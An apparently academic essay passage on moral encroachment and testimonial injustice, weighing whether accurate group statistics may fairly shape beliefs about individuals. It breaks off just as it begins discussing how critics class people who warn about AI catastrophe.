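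Moral encroachment holds that moral stakes also affect how much evidence a belief needs. In a place that has long excluded black people, believing that a black man is staff risks wronging him, so that belief needs stronger evidence. A probability of 91% is enough to believe that it will rain, but not that he is staff. On this view, Agnes has made an epistemic mistake as well as a moral one, and respecting the evidence, properly understood, never requires her to be unfair.

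Basu compares this to the courts, which demand more proof in a criminal trial than in a civil one because more is at stake. But the comparison is incomplete, because a court acts on its verdict, while Agnes might believe the man is staff and never hand him her coat check. So Basu also needs the concept of doxastic wronging, which means wronging a person by what one believes about them, apart from what one does.

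To make it plausible that a belief can wrong someone, Basu imagines a man who says that women are bad drivers but promises never to treat any woman differently because of it. His belief is still insulting. She and Mark Schroeder also point out that an apology for crossing the street to avoid someone would ring hollow if the person apologising still thought him dangerous. These examples suggest that people care what others think of them, not only how others behave. Neither settles the harder question of whether a belief can wrong someone when the believer has done her honest best with the evidence.

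### Different versions of the view

Basu and Schroeder disagree about when a belief wrongs someone. In one of Basu's cases, Nathaniel, an "enlightened" visitor from the North, likes to track how well-staffed social clubs are. At the Cosmos Club he counts every black person he sees as an employee, including Franklin. Basu thinks he wrongs Franklin, even though he is rude to nobody. She also thinks his beliefs about the real attendants are unjustified. She objects that he relies on the results of racism without the care this demands.

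Schroeder thinks that only false beliefs can wrong someone. He tentatively proposes that a belief wrongs a person exactly when it falsely diminishes them by understating their contribution as an agent. He also holds that such a belief always involves an epistemic fault. Goodsell and Hawthorne reply with the case of Cheng, an ancient king of Zhou. Suppose Cheng had to fight hard for his throne, but conspirators forged every record to make the succession look easy. A historian who trusts the records falsely diminishes him. On Schroeder's account, her belief is unjustified however many manuscripts support it, which is very hard to accept.

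Sarah Moss and Renée Bolinger focus on the kind of evidence people use. Moss argues that someone who judges an individual by a group statistic must keep in mind that this individual may be an exception. The statistic can't rule that out, so the belief fails. She applies the same demand to beliefs about what is merely probable. Bolinger focuses on accepting a claim, which means dismissing the chance that it is false and reasoning from it as a premise. Mistakes based on race fall repeatedly on the same people, and the harm accumulates. She therefore allows inferences from "permissible signals", such as a uniform, but not from race.

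Basu concedes a point in a footnote that seems to favour Moss and Bolinger. If someone thinks a 90% chance is too low to justify believing it will rain, Basu says, we can raise the figure until he is satisfied, but the moral resistance to beliefs about people based on race remains however high the figure goes. If that is right, a higher threshold can't be the whole explanation, because strong enough statistics would eventually reach it. The objection must be to using this sort of evidence at all. But Basu can fairly ask Moss and Bolinger why some statistical beliefs about people seem harmless, such as a stranger's guess that someone probably has brown eyes.

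Basu accepts some awkward consequences of her view. People would have to walk on "epistemic eggshells" around members of disadvantaged groups while thinking freely about everyone else, which is a kind of unequal treatment. She also thinks moral stakes can lower the threshold of evidence for belief. Because people have so often dismissed women's reports of sexual assault, a hearer may need less evidence than usual to believe one. Basu doubts that there is a general principle for when the threshold rises and when it falls, which makes her view difficult to apply, and she acknowledges that people could manipulate it.

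A more recent proposal, social group moral encroachment, extends the idea from individuals to whole groups. In its central example, a mostly white audience watches a television series about a hiring committee. Two philosophers have almost identical records, but Smith, who is white, has a degree from an Ivy League university, and Ncube, who is black, has one from a historically disadvantaged university. The viewers conclude that Smith is probably the better philosopher. They have no say in the decision, but when a dominant group holds beliefs like this one, it helps to sustain the inequality that kept Ncube out of the Ivy League. The group therefore needs better evidence than usual. Members of a marginalised group would need less evidence for the same belief, so two viewers could draw the same conclusion from the same episode and only one of them would be justified. This is easier to accept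 if the proposal is about who should be careful, rather than about what the episode gives viewers reason to think.

Barranco Lopez, in *Structural Encroachment*, argues that the believer's own commitments and beliefs, rather than the moral facts of the situation, affect justification. This fits Gendler's observation that her dilemma arises only for people who reject the associations. But the view seems to set a lower standard for a person who has no commitment to equality, and most moral encroachers would want to hold him to the same standard as everyone else.

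### Do these beliefs already break the ordinary rules?

Gardiner thinks the rules of evidence don't need revising, because the offensive beliefs already break them. One of her complaints is that people move from "probably" to "is". If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we may believe that a yellow bird probably died, but not simply that a yellow bird died. Agnes's 91% likewise supports only the belief that the man is probably staff.

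Gardiner supports this with a variation on the Cosmos Club case. The club's staff and members are now racially mixed, and the woman takes Franklin for an attendant because someone who barely knows the club told her he was one. She is more likely to be wrong than in the original case, so if the problem were a high risk of error about a sensitive matter, her mistake should seem worse. Instead, it seems less offensive. Gardiner concludes that the problem lies in basing an outright belief on a statistic alone. Courts seem to share this suspicion. In a standard legal example, which Basu also uses, a bus sideswipes a car at night in a town where the Blue Bus Company owns 80% of the buses. A plaintiff can't win a case against the company on that figure alone, but might win with an eyewitness who is less than 80% reliable.

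Defenders of social group encroachment can answer by changing the example. Suppose that nearly all Ivy League graduates carry green handkerchiefs and graduates of disadvantaged universities carry red ones. The television audience could surely believe that Smith has a green handkerchief in his pocket. The evidence is as statistical as before, and only the moral stakes have changed. The example is not decisive, since Gardiner would presumably say that the audience may believe only that he *probably* has one. Still, it shows that our unease about bare statistics depends a good deal on what they are about.

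Many of Gardiner's other points concern carelessness with numbers. Suppose that in a given year one man in 1,000 from one group commits a robbery, and two in 1,000 from another. The second rate is double the first, yet 998 of every 1,000 men in the second group rob nobody that year. Anyone who grips her bag when a man from that group approaches has misread the figures. People also rely on race and gender when other categories would be more informative. A consultant who knows that most of the women at a firm are administrative assistants may overlook that a particular woman is wearing a laboratory coat and leaving a laboratory. The woman at the Cosmos Club had evidence besides Franklin's suit, because he was 80, which would be a very unusual age for an attendant.

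Gardiner also argues that moral encroachment has strange results. A teacher who expects half his class to do better than average and forms no view about the other half may be kind, but he is not being rational. Or suppose a man's clothes and behaviour give someone good reason to think he belongs to a gang. She then learns that every member of the gang is Asian, as he is. This makes her belief more probable, but it now rests partly on race, so on some versions of encroachment the extra evidence would make her less justified.

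Her point about injustice seems more important. A black American is more likely than a white American to go to prison, and this is wrong partly because of its effect on each person's chances. Someone who refuses to apply the statistic to individuals can't acknowledge that. They also can't see that Ali, the first in her family to attend university, deserves special credit for becoming a professor because it was improbable for her.

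Gardiner recommends believing what the statistic supports, while staying ready to revise that belief. While she was writing her chapter in a coffee shop, two young men asked how her homework was going. She doesn't think they wronged her by assuming she was doing homework, since most young-looking people with notebooks in a coffee shop probably are. But when she said she was writing a book chapter, they kept doubting her and asked for the book's title, and she thinks they treated her badly by doing so.

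Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, identifies a more general flaw in some accurate generalisations, whether or not they are morally charged. A person can have the right figure but apply it beyond the conditions that produced it. Suppose someone measures pine trees on a windy ridge, finds that most are under ten metres, and expects the same of pines in a sheltered valley. Similarly, someone may learn that a group has a higher crime rate and take this to show something about the group's nature, when the rate reflects poverty and exclusion and would change if those conditions changed. Munton recommends finding out what explains the statistic.

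This explains much of the discomfort that true statistics about race can cause, but it doesn't explain Agnes's case. She applies the ratio to the building it describes, on the night when it holds, and she may know that discrimination produced it.

Gardiner nonetheless claims that no belief can be both epistemically impeccable and racist, in a passage that also appears on the page for the podcast episode *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (Journal Entries, 2020). Where the belief itself fits the evidence, she expects to find the mistake in the person's wider understanding, such as an assumption that staff matter less than guests. That may well be true of racist beliefs, but the man at the club could still have grounds for complaint. Barack Obama once said that every black professional man of his age has stood outside a restaurant waiting for his car and had somebody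 hand him their keys. Even if each of those strangers had guessed sensibly, the combined effect of their guesses would still have been unfair, as Bolinger says.

### Starting from a more generous expectation

Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, try to show that ordinary standards of rationality permit people to be slow to draw unflattering conclusions. They work with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a true claim and to 0 for a false one. But accuracy alone doesn't determine whether it is worse to be too confident of a falsehood or too doubtful of a truth. A weather forecaster, for example, may reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed tornado. Babic and Johnson King call such a preference an attitude to epistemic risk, and they think moral reasons can properly shape it.

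In their example, a study of 500 women employed at universities finds that 150 are faculty and 350 are administrative assistants. A reader of the study then meets Mary, who is about to start work at the local university. The reader's credence that Mary is faculty depends partly on what the reader expected before seeing the study, which we can represent as counts of imaginary faculty and assistants she has already met. Suppose the reader thinks it worse to underestimate Mary than to overestimate her, and so begins as if she had met 300 faculty and 100 assistants. Adding the study gives 450 of each, so her credence that Mary is faculty is 0.5. A reader who thinks the two errors about equally bad, and begins with a weak expectation near one half, ends at about 0.31.

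Both readers have obeyed the laws of probability and updated correctly on the evidence. Babic and Johnson King conclude that the first reader is both rational and equitable, which Gendler said was impossible. They say the second reader is "a jerk" if she has no good argument for treating the errors alike, but they don't call her irrational.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on how firmly the first reader holds her expectation as well as on how generous it is. If she had begun as if she had met only three faculty members and one assistant, her average expectation would have been the same, 75%, but her credence after the study would be 153 out of 504, or about 0.30. To stay at one half, she has to begin as if she had met 400 women, and a dislike of underestimating Mary doesn't seem to make her expectation that firm. Even then, a study ten times as large with the same proportions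 would bring her down to one third. Babic and Johnson King accept this, since they want reluctance to give way in the end.

Being generous to Mary also creates a moral difficulty. The reader's credence that Mary is faculty equals her estimate of the share of women in such jobs who are faculty. She now puts that share at 50%, so if the study is right that it is about 30%, she has underestimated the inequality that women face. Babic and Johnson King insist that people must sometimes accept such statistics to fight the injustice behind them. The reader can accept that the study found 30%, but it is odd for someone who cares about the injustice to be so slow to believe that it is this severe.

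### Goodsell and Hawthorne's case against encroachment

Goodsell and Hawthorne deny that morality affects justification at all. They begin by doubting that the belief wronged Franklin. At their imaginary Universe Club, discrimination has ensured that almost everyone from a certain ethnic group is staff. Sally, a union organiser from that group, sees Jim, who is also from it. She takes him for staff and introduces herself, hoping to help the workers unionise, but Jim is a member and an eminent scholar. Sally has made the same inference as the woman at the Cosmos Club, from the same kind of statistic, yet it is far from clear that she has wronged him. If she hasn't, what wronged Franklin was probably the order to fetch a coat, or the attitude behind it.

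Basu would presumably say the same about Sally as she does about Nathaniel. Goodsell and Hawthorne think Nathaniel seems objectionable because he regards the staff as things to count, and Sally doesn't. Their example is persuasive, although a defender of doxastic wronging could answer that Sally wrongs Jim slightly and that her good intentions make the wrong easy to forgive.

Their next case challenges the appeal to a threshold. A club admitted only white members until this morning, when its racist owner had an unforeseeable change of heart. Jacob is the first non-white member. Jerry, who knows the old policy, assumes that Jacob is staff. Jerry is surely justified in believing that the owner is still racist, and that belief doesn't wrong Jacob. Together with what Jerry knows for certain, it implies that Jacob is staff. The conclusion is at least as probable as the one uncertain premise, so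 inferring it adds no risk of error. Moral encroachers must therefore say that Jerry may believe the premise but not what plainly follows from it. That position is consistent, but it gives up one of the most ordinary ways of extending what we know.

The main argument concerns credences, because many of the examples that motivate moral encroachment involve no outright belief. The woman who tightens her grip on her handbag doesn't believe that the stranger will rob her. If she did, she would run. Victor, who relaxes when he hears women's voices outside the office, merely thinks it unlikely that they are managers. Raising the threshold for belief doesn't make her suspicion or his doubt unjustified. Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that if these attitudes are unjustified for moral reasons, then moral considerations must change which credences are justified.

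Goodsell and Hawthorne then make Victor's case precise. He knows that the company employs 1,000 women and that exactly ten of them are managers, and he has no evidence that singles out Joan, whose voice he hears. By the laws of probability, his credences about the 1,000 women must average 1%. If he raises his credence about Joan to 30% for moral reasons, his credences about the other 999 must average about 0.97%. Goodsell and Hawthorne call it unfair as well as irrational to favor Joan at the expense of women he hasn't overheard. If we owe more to the person in front of us than to names on a staff list, that could be a reason to be courteous to Joan, but it can't make her more likely to be a manager.

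If Victor tried to be generous by giving each woman a 10% chance of being a manager, he would expect 100 managers while knowing that there are ten. Goodsell and Hawthorne imagine offering him a bet on each woman, with a stake of 1 and a prize of slightly less than 100. If he took all 1,000 bets, he would be certain to lose money. If he is sensible, he will refuse some of them, and by refusing he treats those women as unlikely to be managers, whatever credences he claims to have.

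People seldom know the exact figure for a whole population, so Goodsell and Hawthorne also consider samples. Victor now picks 300 of the 1,000 women apparently at random and learns that none is a manager. If there were ten managers in all, this would happen about 3% of the time. If there were 100, the chance would be roughly one in a hundred million billion. To keep expecting many women managers, he must suspect that something biased his selection towards women who aren't managers. He would also be treating the company leniently by explaining away the best evidence that its boss is sexist. The reader who is generous to Mary faces a milder form of the same objection.

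These arguments are very effective against anyone who wants morality to adjust credences, but less effective against a more cautious encroacher who leaves Agnes's credence at 91% and says only that she mustn't settle on the belief. That position is coherent, but it gives up much of what made encroachment attractive. It gives no grounds for objecting to the handbag or to Victor, and a man who learned that Agnes was 91% sure he was staff would be little comforted to hear that she had withheld belief.

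Goodsell and Hawthorne conclude that "Gendler's tragedy" is real, but they don't find it paralysing. If morality requires someone to avoid a belief, she should avoid it, even though it may still be the belief that best fits her evidence. In Basu's terms, they give morality priority in deciding what to do but don't let it change how evidence is assessed.

### With only a group statistic

Agnes knows only the ratio, and clothes don't distinguish staff from guests at her club. The dilemmist tells her that she will go wrong whatever she believes, and the pluralist gives her two verdicts but no way to choose between them. Basu would have her look for more evidence before settling on a belief. Schroeder agrees, and adds that if the man is staff, she won't have wronged him by believing it. Moss would have her keep in mind that he may be one of the five guests, even while she thinks he is probably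 staff. Bolinger would forbid her to treat the matter as closed, because race is not a permissible signal.

Gardiner would let Agnes believe that the man is probably staff, as long as she drops the belief at the first sign that he isn't. Munton would advise her to remember what produced the ratio and not to expect it at another club. Babic and Johnson King's proposal helps less here, because Agnes's figure covers everyone in the building and leaves no room for a generous starting point. They reply, correctly, that people in real life nearly always know something more about the individual, but that information could raise or lower the probability that he is staff. Goodsell and Hawthorne would have her be 91% confident that he is staff and treat him politely.

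None of this advice would excuse Agnes for handing the man her coat check. She can ask him where the cloakroom is, as she might ask anyone, and it then makes little difference whether she "believes" he is staff. It also makes little difference in an emergency. If her friend collapses and she needs a member of staff at once, she should run to him, because he is very probably staff and none of the white men in tuxedos are. Even if she withheld belief, she could choose him based on her credence that he is staff.

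## What changes when the person judged is a speaker?

The man at Agnes's club never says anything. Suppose he sees her coming with her coat check and tells her that he is a guest. Before he speaks, the odds are ten to one that he is staff. If every guest would say this and only one member of staff in a hundred would, the remark is a hundred times as probable if he is a guest as it is if he is staff. The odds are then ten to one that he is a guest, so Agnes's confidence that he is staff should fall from 91% to 9%.

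That happens only if she gives his word its proper weight. If she also thinks that black men often lie about such things, and treats his remark as only ten times as probable from a guest as from someone who isn't one, she ends up at even odds that he is a guest. Like Puddifoot's hiring panel, she has let a stereotype weaken her evidence about an individual, in this case his own word.

### What a hearer has to estimate

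How far a hearer believes a claim depends on both the claim and the speaker. De Bruin (2025), in *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice*, quotes the philosopher Jeremy Wanderer's analysis, in which the hearer considers how plausible the claim is, given her other beliefs, and how far she trusts the speaker on this occasion. Trusting him means thinking him both competent to judge the matter and sincere.

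Pettigrew (2023) points out in *What is the characteristic wrong of testimonial injustice?* that a hearer may doubt a speaker's competence for several reasons. The hearer may suspect that the speaker uses a bad method, applies a good method badly, or has never had access to the evidence. In Pettigrew's main example, Cal is visiting Glasgow and has no idea whether the Central station is to his left or his right. Elspeth, who lives there, tells him it is to the right. Cal's evidence about such directions should make him 85% confident that she is correct, but he thinks women are worse at directions than his evidence suggests, so he becomes only 70% confident. Her testimony therefore multiplies his odds by a little over two, when it should have multiplied them by nearly six.

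Cal could doubt a claim because it is implausible, without having a low opinion of Elspeth. If she had told him something that he gave only one chance in a hundred, the full factor of nearly six would have raised his estimate to about 5%.

Sincerity is the hardest of these to judge. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez (2022), in *Testimonial Injustice*, review experiments in which liars hold eye contact longer than people telling the truth. In one well-known study, 509 people, including police officers, judges and psychiatrists, watched videotapes of people lying or telling the truth. Only the US Secret Service members did better than chance at spotting the liars. A speaker's reputation is a better guide, but a stranger doesn't have one, so the hearer may fall back on what she believes about people like him.

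### Fricker on prejudice and credibility

*Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker 2007) gives the standard account of how this can wrong a speaker. One of its examples is from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father badly wants to know what happened to his son, but he dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

Fricker thinks hearers need stereotypes to judge speakers quickly, and that relying on them may be entirely proper. A hearer's duty is to match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is offering the truth. Giving a speaker less credence than he is due, which Fricker calls a credibility deficit, isn't always an injustice. Suppose a philosopher looks up a man she has met, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives little weight to his views on moral theory. He is actually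 an ethicist in a medical department. Fricker calls this an innocent error. Even if the philosopher had been careless in looking him up, her mistake would have been stupid but not a testimonial injustice.

A credibility deficit becomes an injustice when it results from prejudice, which Fricker understands as a judgement that resists counter-evidence because the person making it has some emotional investment in it. In her central case, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity, such as race or gender. Such prejudices affect how people are treated in work, education, politics and the courts, so Fricker calls the resulting injustices systematic. Other testimonial injustices are incidental. For example, the referees of a scientific journal may be dogmatically hostile to a research method, or scientists at a conference may dismiss anything that a philosopher of science says. This may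 ruin a speaker's career, but the prejudice doesn't expose them to mistreatment everywhere else.

Fricker's most serious example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935. Tom Robinson, a black man, is accused of raping Mayella Ewell, a white woman. Whoever beat her led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker stresses that the jurors fail in two ways: they miss the truth, and they wrong Robinson as someone who knows it. They would have been both accurate and fair if they had believed him. Fricker's central cases contain no dilemma, because the stereotypes in them are faulty.

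### When the stereotype is accurate

Fricker describes a hearer who distrusts a speaker because she takes his shifty manner to be a reliable sign of dishonesty, when in fact he is honest and extremely shy. Fricker says that the hearer has done nothing wrong. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez doubt that the sign is reliable, and ask what we should say if the hearer is a white man and the speaker a shy African American woman. He may be judging her manner more harshly than he would judge someone else's, and neither he nor anyone else has a good way to find out.

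Whether the shy speaker suffers a credibility deficit depends on how we measure the credibility she is due. If we measure it by the hearer's evidence, she suffers no deficit. *Credibility Deficits, Memory Errors and the Criminal Trial* measures it by the speaker's true reliability instead, and notes that Fricker describes the television detective Columbo as suffering a deficit, although his bumbling manner gives suspects good evidence that he is a fool. If we measure by true reliability, a hearer who relies on an accurate base rate will give too little credibility to every speaker who is more reliable than her group's average. Gendler's dilemma arises here because the hearer has followed the evidence but still given the speaker less credibility than she deserves.

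Puddifoot describes a case of this kind in her 2021 book *How Stereotypes Deceive Us*. In some societies women are less likely than men to have scientific expertise, perhaps because schools and employers have discriminated against them. People can learn this from figures on training, without ill will, and would change their minds if the figures changed. A woman who works in science then offers an expert opinion, and her colleagues give it less weight because she is a woman. The harm to her is much like the harm to Marge, but Puddifoot argues that it need not involve prejudice in Fricker's sense.

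Smith (2025), in *Accurate Stereotypes and Testimonial Injustice*, worries that this excuses the colleagues, and offers two ways to hold them responsible. One is to look for prejudice in where they apply the stereotype. Smith imagines a journalist with fifteen minutes to find some Manchester City supporters, who approaches a group of men outside a pub because men are more likely than women to attend matches. That seems fine, especially as the journalist would gladly have quoted any woman who came forward. Elsie is in another pub, wearing her City shirt after attending the match. The men around her ignore her point about the referee, then discuss it eagerly when a man repeats it a few minutes later. They may hold the same accurate stereotype as the journalist, but they know she was at the match. Smith suspects that people who ignore such obvious evidence share the prejudice that kept women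 away from football in the first place, though she admits that this is hard to prove.

Her other reply is that the colleagues' stereotype isn't accurate once we say whom it describes. "Women lack scientific expertise" is true of women as a whole, because few receive scientific training, but it isn't evidence about women who have received it. So either the colleagues are using an irrelevant fact, or they believe that women *who work in science* lack expertise, which is false. Smith notes that most men lack scientific expertise too. Colleagues who were merely applying a fact about the general population would therefore also doubt every man in the laboratory.

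Puddifoot (2025), in *Replies to contributors*, agrees that false stereotypes sometimes lie behind apparently accurate ones, but is reluctant to attribute every case to prejudice. She wants to distinguish people who dismiss a speaker because they are prejudiced from people who do so because they grew up in a society shaped by prejudice. Psychological evidence suggests that stereotypes affect how people treat evidence even when people have no emotional investment in the stereotypes. We could define prejudice as using a stereotype out of context, but Puddifoot thinks most people mean something different by the word.

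De Bruin describes one way people could make the colleagues' mistake without prejudice. Many Americans think of Floridians as elderly, but only 17% of Floridians are 65 or over, and far more are between 20 and 44. The stereotype seems to come from comparing Florida with the whole country, where the figure is 13%. According to a model by Bordalo and other economists, people describe a group by whatever distinguishes it from other groups, even if most of its members lack the trait. De Bruin applies this to education. In the 2020 US census, 28% of black Americans and 42% of non-Hispanic white Americans had a bachelor's degree. The same habit would lead people to infer from that gap that black people are uneducated, a false and harmful belief that they could form without hostility.

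Smith and Puddifoot disagree mainly about blame. Neither thinks the colleagues have judged the woman accurately, so her case isn't an example of the fairness version of Gendler's dilemma. The colleagues would be both fairer and more accurate if they compared her with other trained scientists. The dilemma would return if the women in the laboratory were on average less expert than the men, perhaps because it had only recently begun to hire women and they had less experience. But the women could also be more expert on average. Jennifer Saul, writing in the same symposium, describes people who think a woman with the same record as a man is probably the better candidate, because she has overcome more to achieve it. A hearer who knows that women in general have less scientific training can't tell from this whether the women in a particular laboratory know less than the men.

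### Judgements that make themselves true

Even a gap among trained people may be partly caused by those who expected it. De Bruin calls this self-fulfilling testimonial injustice and explains it with a 1993 model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury. In the model, employers can't directly see which workers have trained. They assume, without good reason, that workers of colour are less likely to have trained, and they demand more proof from them. These workers then gain less from training, so fewer of them train.

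As an invented example, suppose training costs a worker 10, and a job that requires it pays 30 more than one that doesn't. If employers give such jobs to half the trained workers in one group, training is worth 15 on average and workers will pay for it. If employers are suspicious of another group and give the jobs to only a quarter of its trained workers, training is worth 7.5 and workers won't pay for it. The employers will then observe, correctly, that the second group has less training, even though the two groups may have been equally able and willing to learn.

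De Bruin's empirical evidence comes from Glover and colleagues' 2017 study of a French grocery chain. Cashiers of North African or sub-Saharan origin scanned items more slowly, and took longer between customers, when they worked under a prejudiced manager, most likely because these managers avoided them and so supervised them less. Under other managers, the minority cashiers did better than their colleagues. The unfair treatment didn't show in the firm-wide averages, where the two groups performed equally, apparently because the firm had set a higher bar when hiring minority cashiers.

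De Bruin says that hearers can make a low opinion of speakers come true without being hostile to them. The model shows that this is possible, but the study doesn't show that it happens, because the French managers in it were prejudiced. The study also measured how fast people worked, not whether anyone believed them. De Bruin replies that someone who doubts a plasterer's skill because she is a woman is doubting what she knows. That is reasonable, though he acknowledges knowing of no similar study in a profession where the work is mainly intellectual.

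The same thing could happen to a speaker. After people have dismissed Marge for long enough, she becomes frustrated and semi-articulate, and begins to resemble the hysterical woman they took her for. De Bruin adds that people who lose confidence in their own knowledge have less reason to maintain or share it. He thinks the injustice to such a speaker lies in the damage to her confidence and in how she became less credible. He doesn't think a hearer with a low opinion of her wrongs her as a knower, because by then that opinion is accurate.

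If he is right, a hearer who uses an accurate statistic about a group of speakers may be helping to keep it true, an effect we miss if we judge accuracy one conversation at a time. Giving the speakers more credence than the statistic supports would make the hearer less accurate today, but it might help to make the statistic out of date.

### Unequal treatment without a mistake

Pettigrew asks why discounting a speaker wrongs the speaker. Harm can't be the whole explanation, because the speaker isn't always harmed. When Cal doubts Elspeth's directions to the station, she still knows the way, and he is the one who may miss his train. A police officer may think that a woman is overreacting to her husband's threats but send help anyway, because the rules require it. Fricker's explanation is that the hearer treats the speaker as a mere source of information and not as a fellow inquirer. Pettigrew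 rejects this too, because Cal would have believed Elspeth if he had treated her as a mere source, like a signpost.

In another version of the example, Cal's evidence is too messy to settle on one figure, and any confidence from 80% to 90% in a stranger's directions would be permissible. He becomes 81% confident when a woman directs him and 89% confident when a man does. Neither figure is an error, but Pettigrew thinks that Cal still wrongs the women. The gap is larger than it looks, because if Cal starts from even odds, a woman's word multiplies them by about four and a man's by about eight, so a man's word counts for nearly twice as much.

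The example assumes that evidence can permit a range of responses, which some philosophers deny. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez doubt that a hearer owes a speaker an exact degree of credence, and partly for this reason they think nobody can establish that a particular hearer committed a testimonial injustice on a particular occasion. But they accept that patterns can be visible. If someone consistently gives lower scores to women's CVs than to equivalent CVs from men, we know he is treating women and men unequally, even if we can't say whether the women's scores are too low or the men's too high.

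To explain what is wrong with such inequality, Pettigrew adapts an account from Rachel Fraser's 2023 article on aesthetic injustice. Fraser holds that justice requires people to meet as equals. A hearer violates this requirement if he is guided by an assumption that helps mark the speaker's group as socially inferior. A minor example is the assumption that women are bad at directions. Pettigrew adds that this is unjust only if the hearer does it *without warrant*, because some people deserve low esteem. Someone who betrays dissidents to a murderous regime, for example, has no grounds to complain that others look down on him.

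One of Pettigrew's cases raises a problem for this account. Elspeth now wears the badge of a mountaineering society, and Cal's evidence supports 99% confidence in her directions, but he is only 90% confident because she is a woman. He still thinks she is far better at directions than he is, so he hardly treats her as his inferior. Pettigrew answers that Cal is assuming women rank below men on average, and that such assumptions prevent *other* men and women from meeting as equals when a hearer knows nothing about their individual skill. This reply saves the account, but it makes Elspeth's complaint depend on what happens to other people, when she seems to have a complaint of her own.

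With the 81% and the 89%, Cal faces no dilemma, because he could give everyone 85% and lose nothing. Equal treatment conflicts with accuracy only when the evidence supports giving women less credence. What Pettigrew would say in that case depends on what "warrant" means. If it means evidence, a hearer who relies on an accurate statistic does no injustice, and Gendler's dilemma can't arise. If it means something the speaker has earned, the dilemma remains, because no individual woman earned her group's average in the way the informer earned the contempt he receives. Pettigrew's wording suggests that "warrant" means evidence, although the example of the informer suggests that it means something earned.

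### What did the jury get wrong?

Pettigrew also offers a reading of the trial of Tom Robinson. Defendants usually say they are innocent whether or not they are, so a denial is very weak evidence, and jurors need no prejudice about black men's honesty to see this. Their verdict then depends on the physical evidence and on how probable they found each version of events beforehand. Pettigrew suggests that the prejudice lay in those prior probabilities. The jurors were so sure that a black man was very likely to commit rape and very unlikely to want a platonic friendship with a white woman that they disregarded the evidence about Robinson's arm. On this reading, they did him a terrible injustice, but not a testimonial one.

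The novel gives Fricker some support. In his closing speech, Robinson's lawyer attacks the assumptions that all black people lie and that black men are a danger to women. De Bruin suggests a third reading, in which the jurors knew that Robinson was innocent and convicted him out of racism, so they never misjudged his credibility. Fricker insists that they believed he was guilty, since otherwise his lawyer would have had no reason to plead with them to believe him.

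We can't tell from the novel which prejudice led the jurors to their verdict, and Pettigrew grants that they probably had both. But his distinction is useful outside the courtroom. A hearer may say that he has nothing against a speaker and simply finds her story unlikely. This can be a fair reason for doubt, as it would be if Elspeth told Cal something bizarre. But it can also conceal a prejudice that made the story seem unlikely.

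### When base rates favour the speaker

Puddifoot thinks accuracy and fairness sometimes conflict and sometimes agree, and the slogan "Believe women" may be a case where they agree. In September 2018, Christine Blasey Ford testified at the confirmation hearings of Brett Kavanaugh, the US Supreme Court nominee she had accused of sexual assault. The next day, the slogan appeared in a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. Critics objected that nobody should believe an accusation without investigating it. The novelist Margaret Atwood said it would be more useful to listen to all women and take them seriously enough to investigate.

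In *#BelieveWomen and the Ethics of Belief*, Bolinger answers that believing a speaker is different from believing what she says. If a screen shows the temperature in Death Valley 74% of the time and a random number otherwise, a viewer can believe the screen, in the sense of treating its readings as evidence, without being sure of the temperature. Similarly, believing a speaker means treating her word as evidence of at least some minimum strength, and investigating what happened before investigating whether she is lying. Bolinger argues that hearers owe this to anyone they have no specific reason to doubt, and that being a woman is not such a reason. A hearer can believe two people who contradict each other by counting the testimony of both as evidence.

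Bolinger measures the strength of testimony by how far it raises the hearer's credence, but this measure works badly for surprising claims. Suppose a hearer gives a claim one chance in 10,000, and a speaker's testimony multiplies those odds by 20. He has taken her very seriously, but his credence has risen only to about 0.2%. The multiplier seems a better measure of how far he trusts her.

Base rates support Bolinger's case. A 2016 meta-analysis by Claire Ferguson and John Malouff found that about 5% of rape reports to police were false. Bolinger thinks this is probably too high, because the police records did not separate reports that investigators had disproved from those that had too little evidence. Taken at face value, the figure means such reports are reliable about 95% of the time. Denials deserve less trust, as Bolinger says, because an accused person has a strong motive to deny the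 charge whether or not it is true.

Finding that 5% of reports are false doesn't quite show that 95% are reliable. Police may miss some false reports, and they haven't shown a report to be true just by not classifying it as false. The figure also covers only reports to the police. But it would have to be badly wrong for doubt to be a sensible starting point. Even if there were four times as many false reports as the study found, 80% of reports would still be true.

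Surveys suggest that doubt is common, though they are hard to interpret. Ms. Magazine's *Believing Women (or Not) Shapes More Than Sexual Assault Cases* (2026) reports a US survey in which 47% of men and 34% of women agreed that women sometimes lie about sexual harassment or assault. But anyone who accepts the 5% figure should agree too, so the answers don't show how often people think women lie. Police behaviour is better evidence. According to *Incredible Women*, officers tend to start from doubt when women report sexual assault, although false reports are uncommon. An officer who does this neglects the base rate and treats the woman unfairly, and could correct both faults by trusting her more.

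Another, purely moral argument for believing accusers is that disbelief harms victims further. A Cardiff University blog post raises the worry that this harm gives people a reason to *express* belief but not to have it, since nobody can believe something at will. The argument from base rates avoids this problem because it appeals to evidence.

That evidence concerns a kind of accusation and can't settle an individual case. Mayella Ewell was also a woman reporting a rape, and Tilton (2022) observes in *Rape Myths, Catastrophe, and Credibility* that people often take such allegations extremely seriously when a white woman accuses a black man. The Alabama jurors were already inclined to believe her. Suppose one of them had started from the modern figure and been 95% confident that Robinson was guilty, which is odds of 19 to 1. If her injuries were a thousand times as probable given a different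 attacker who could use his left arm as they were given Robinson, the juror's confidence should have fallen to about 2%.

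## In what classes are AI risk warners placed, and what are the records of those classes?

An AI risk warner is someone who publicly says that AI may cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Critics often class such people as failed prophets, cultists, or people with something to sell, and think these classes deserve little trust. Philosophers don't seem to have applied Gendler's argument to AI risk warners by name, so whether it fits them is an open question. Her dilemma needs an accurate generalisation, which has to rest on a count of people who resemble those now giving the warnings, not just on a class's bad reputation. Bolinger supported the slogan "Believe women" with an imperfect count of false reports to the police, but people who discount warnings about AI seldom have any count at all.

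### The latest prophets of doom

At a conference panel on AI, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said she wasn't worried about existential risk, because people had once thought that everything from trains to electricity would end the world. On this reasoning, earlier fears came to nothing, so this one probably will too.

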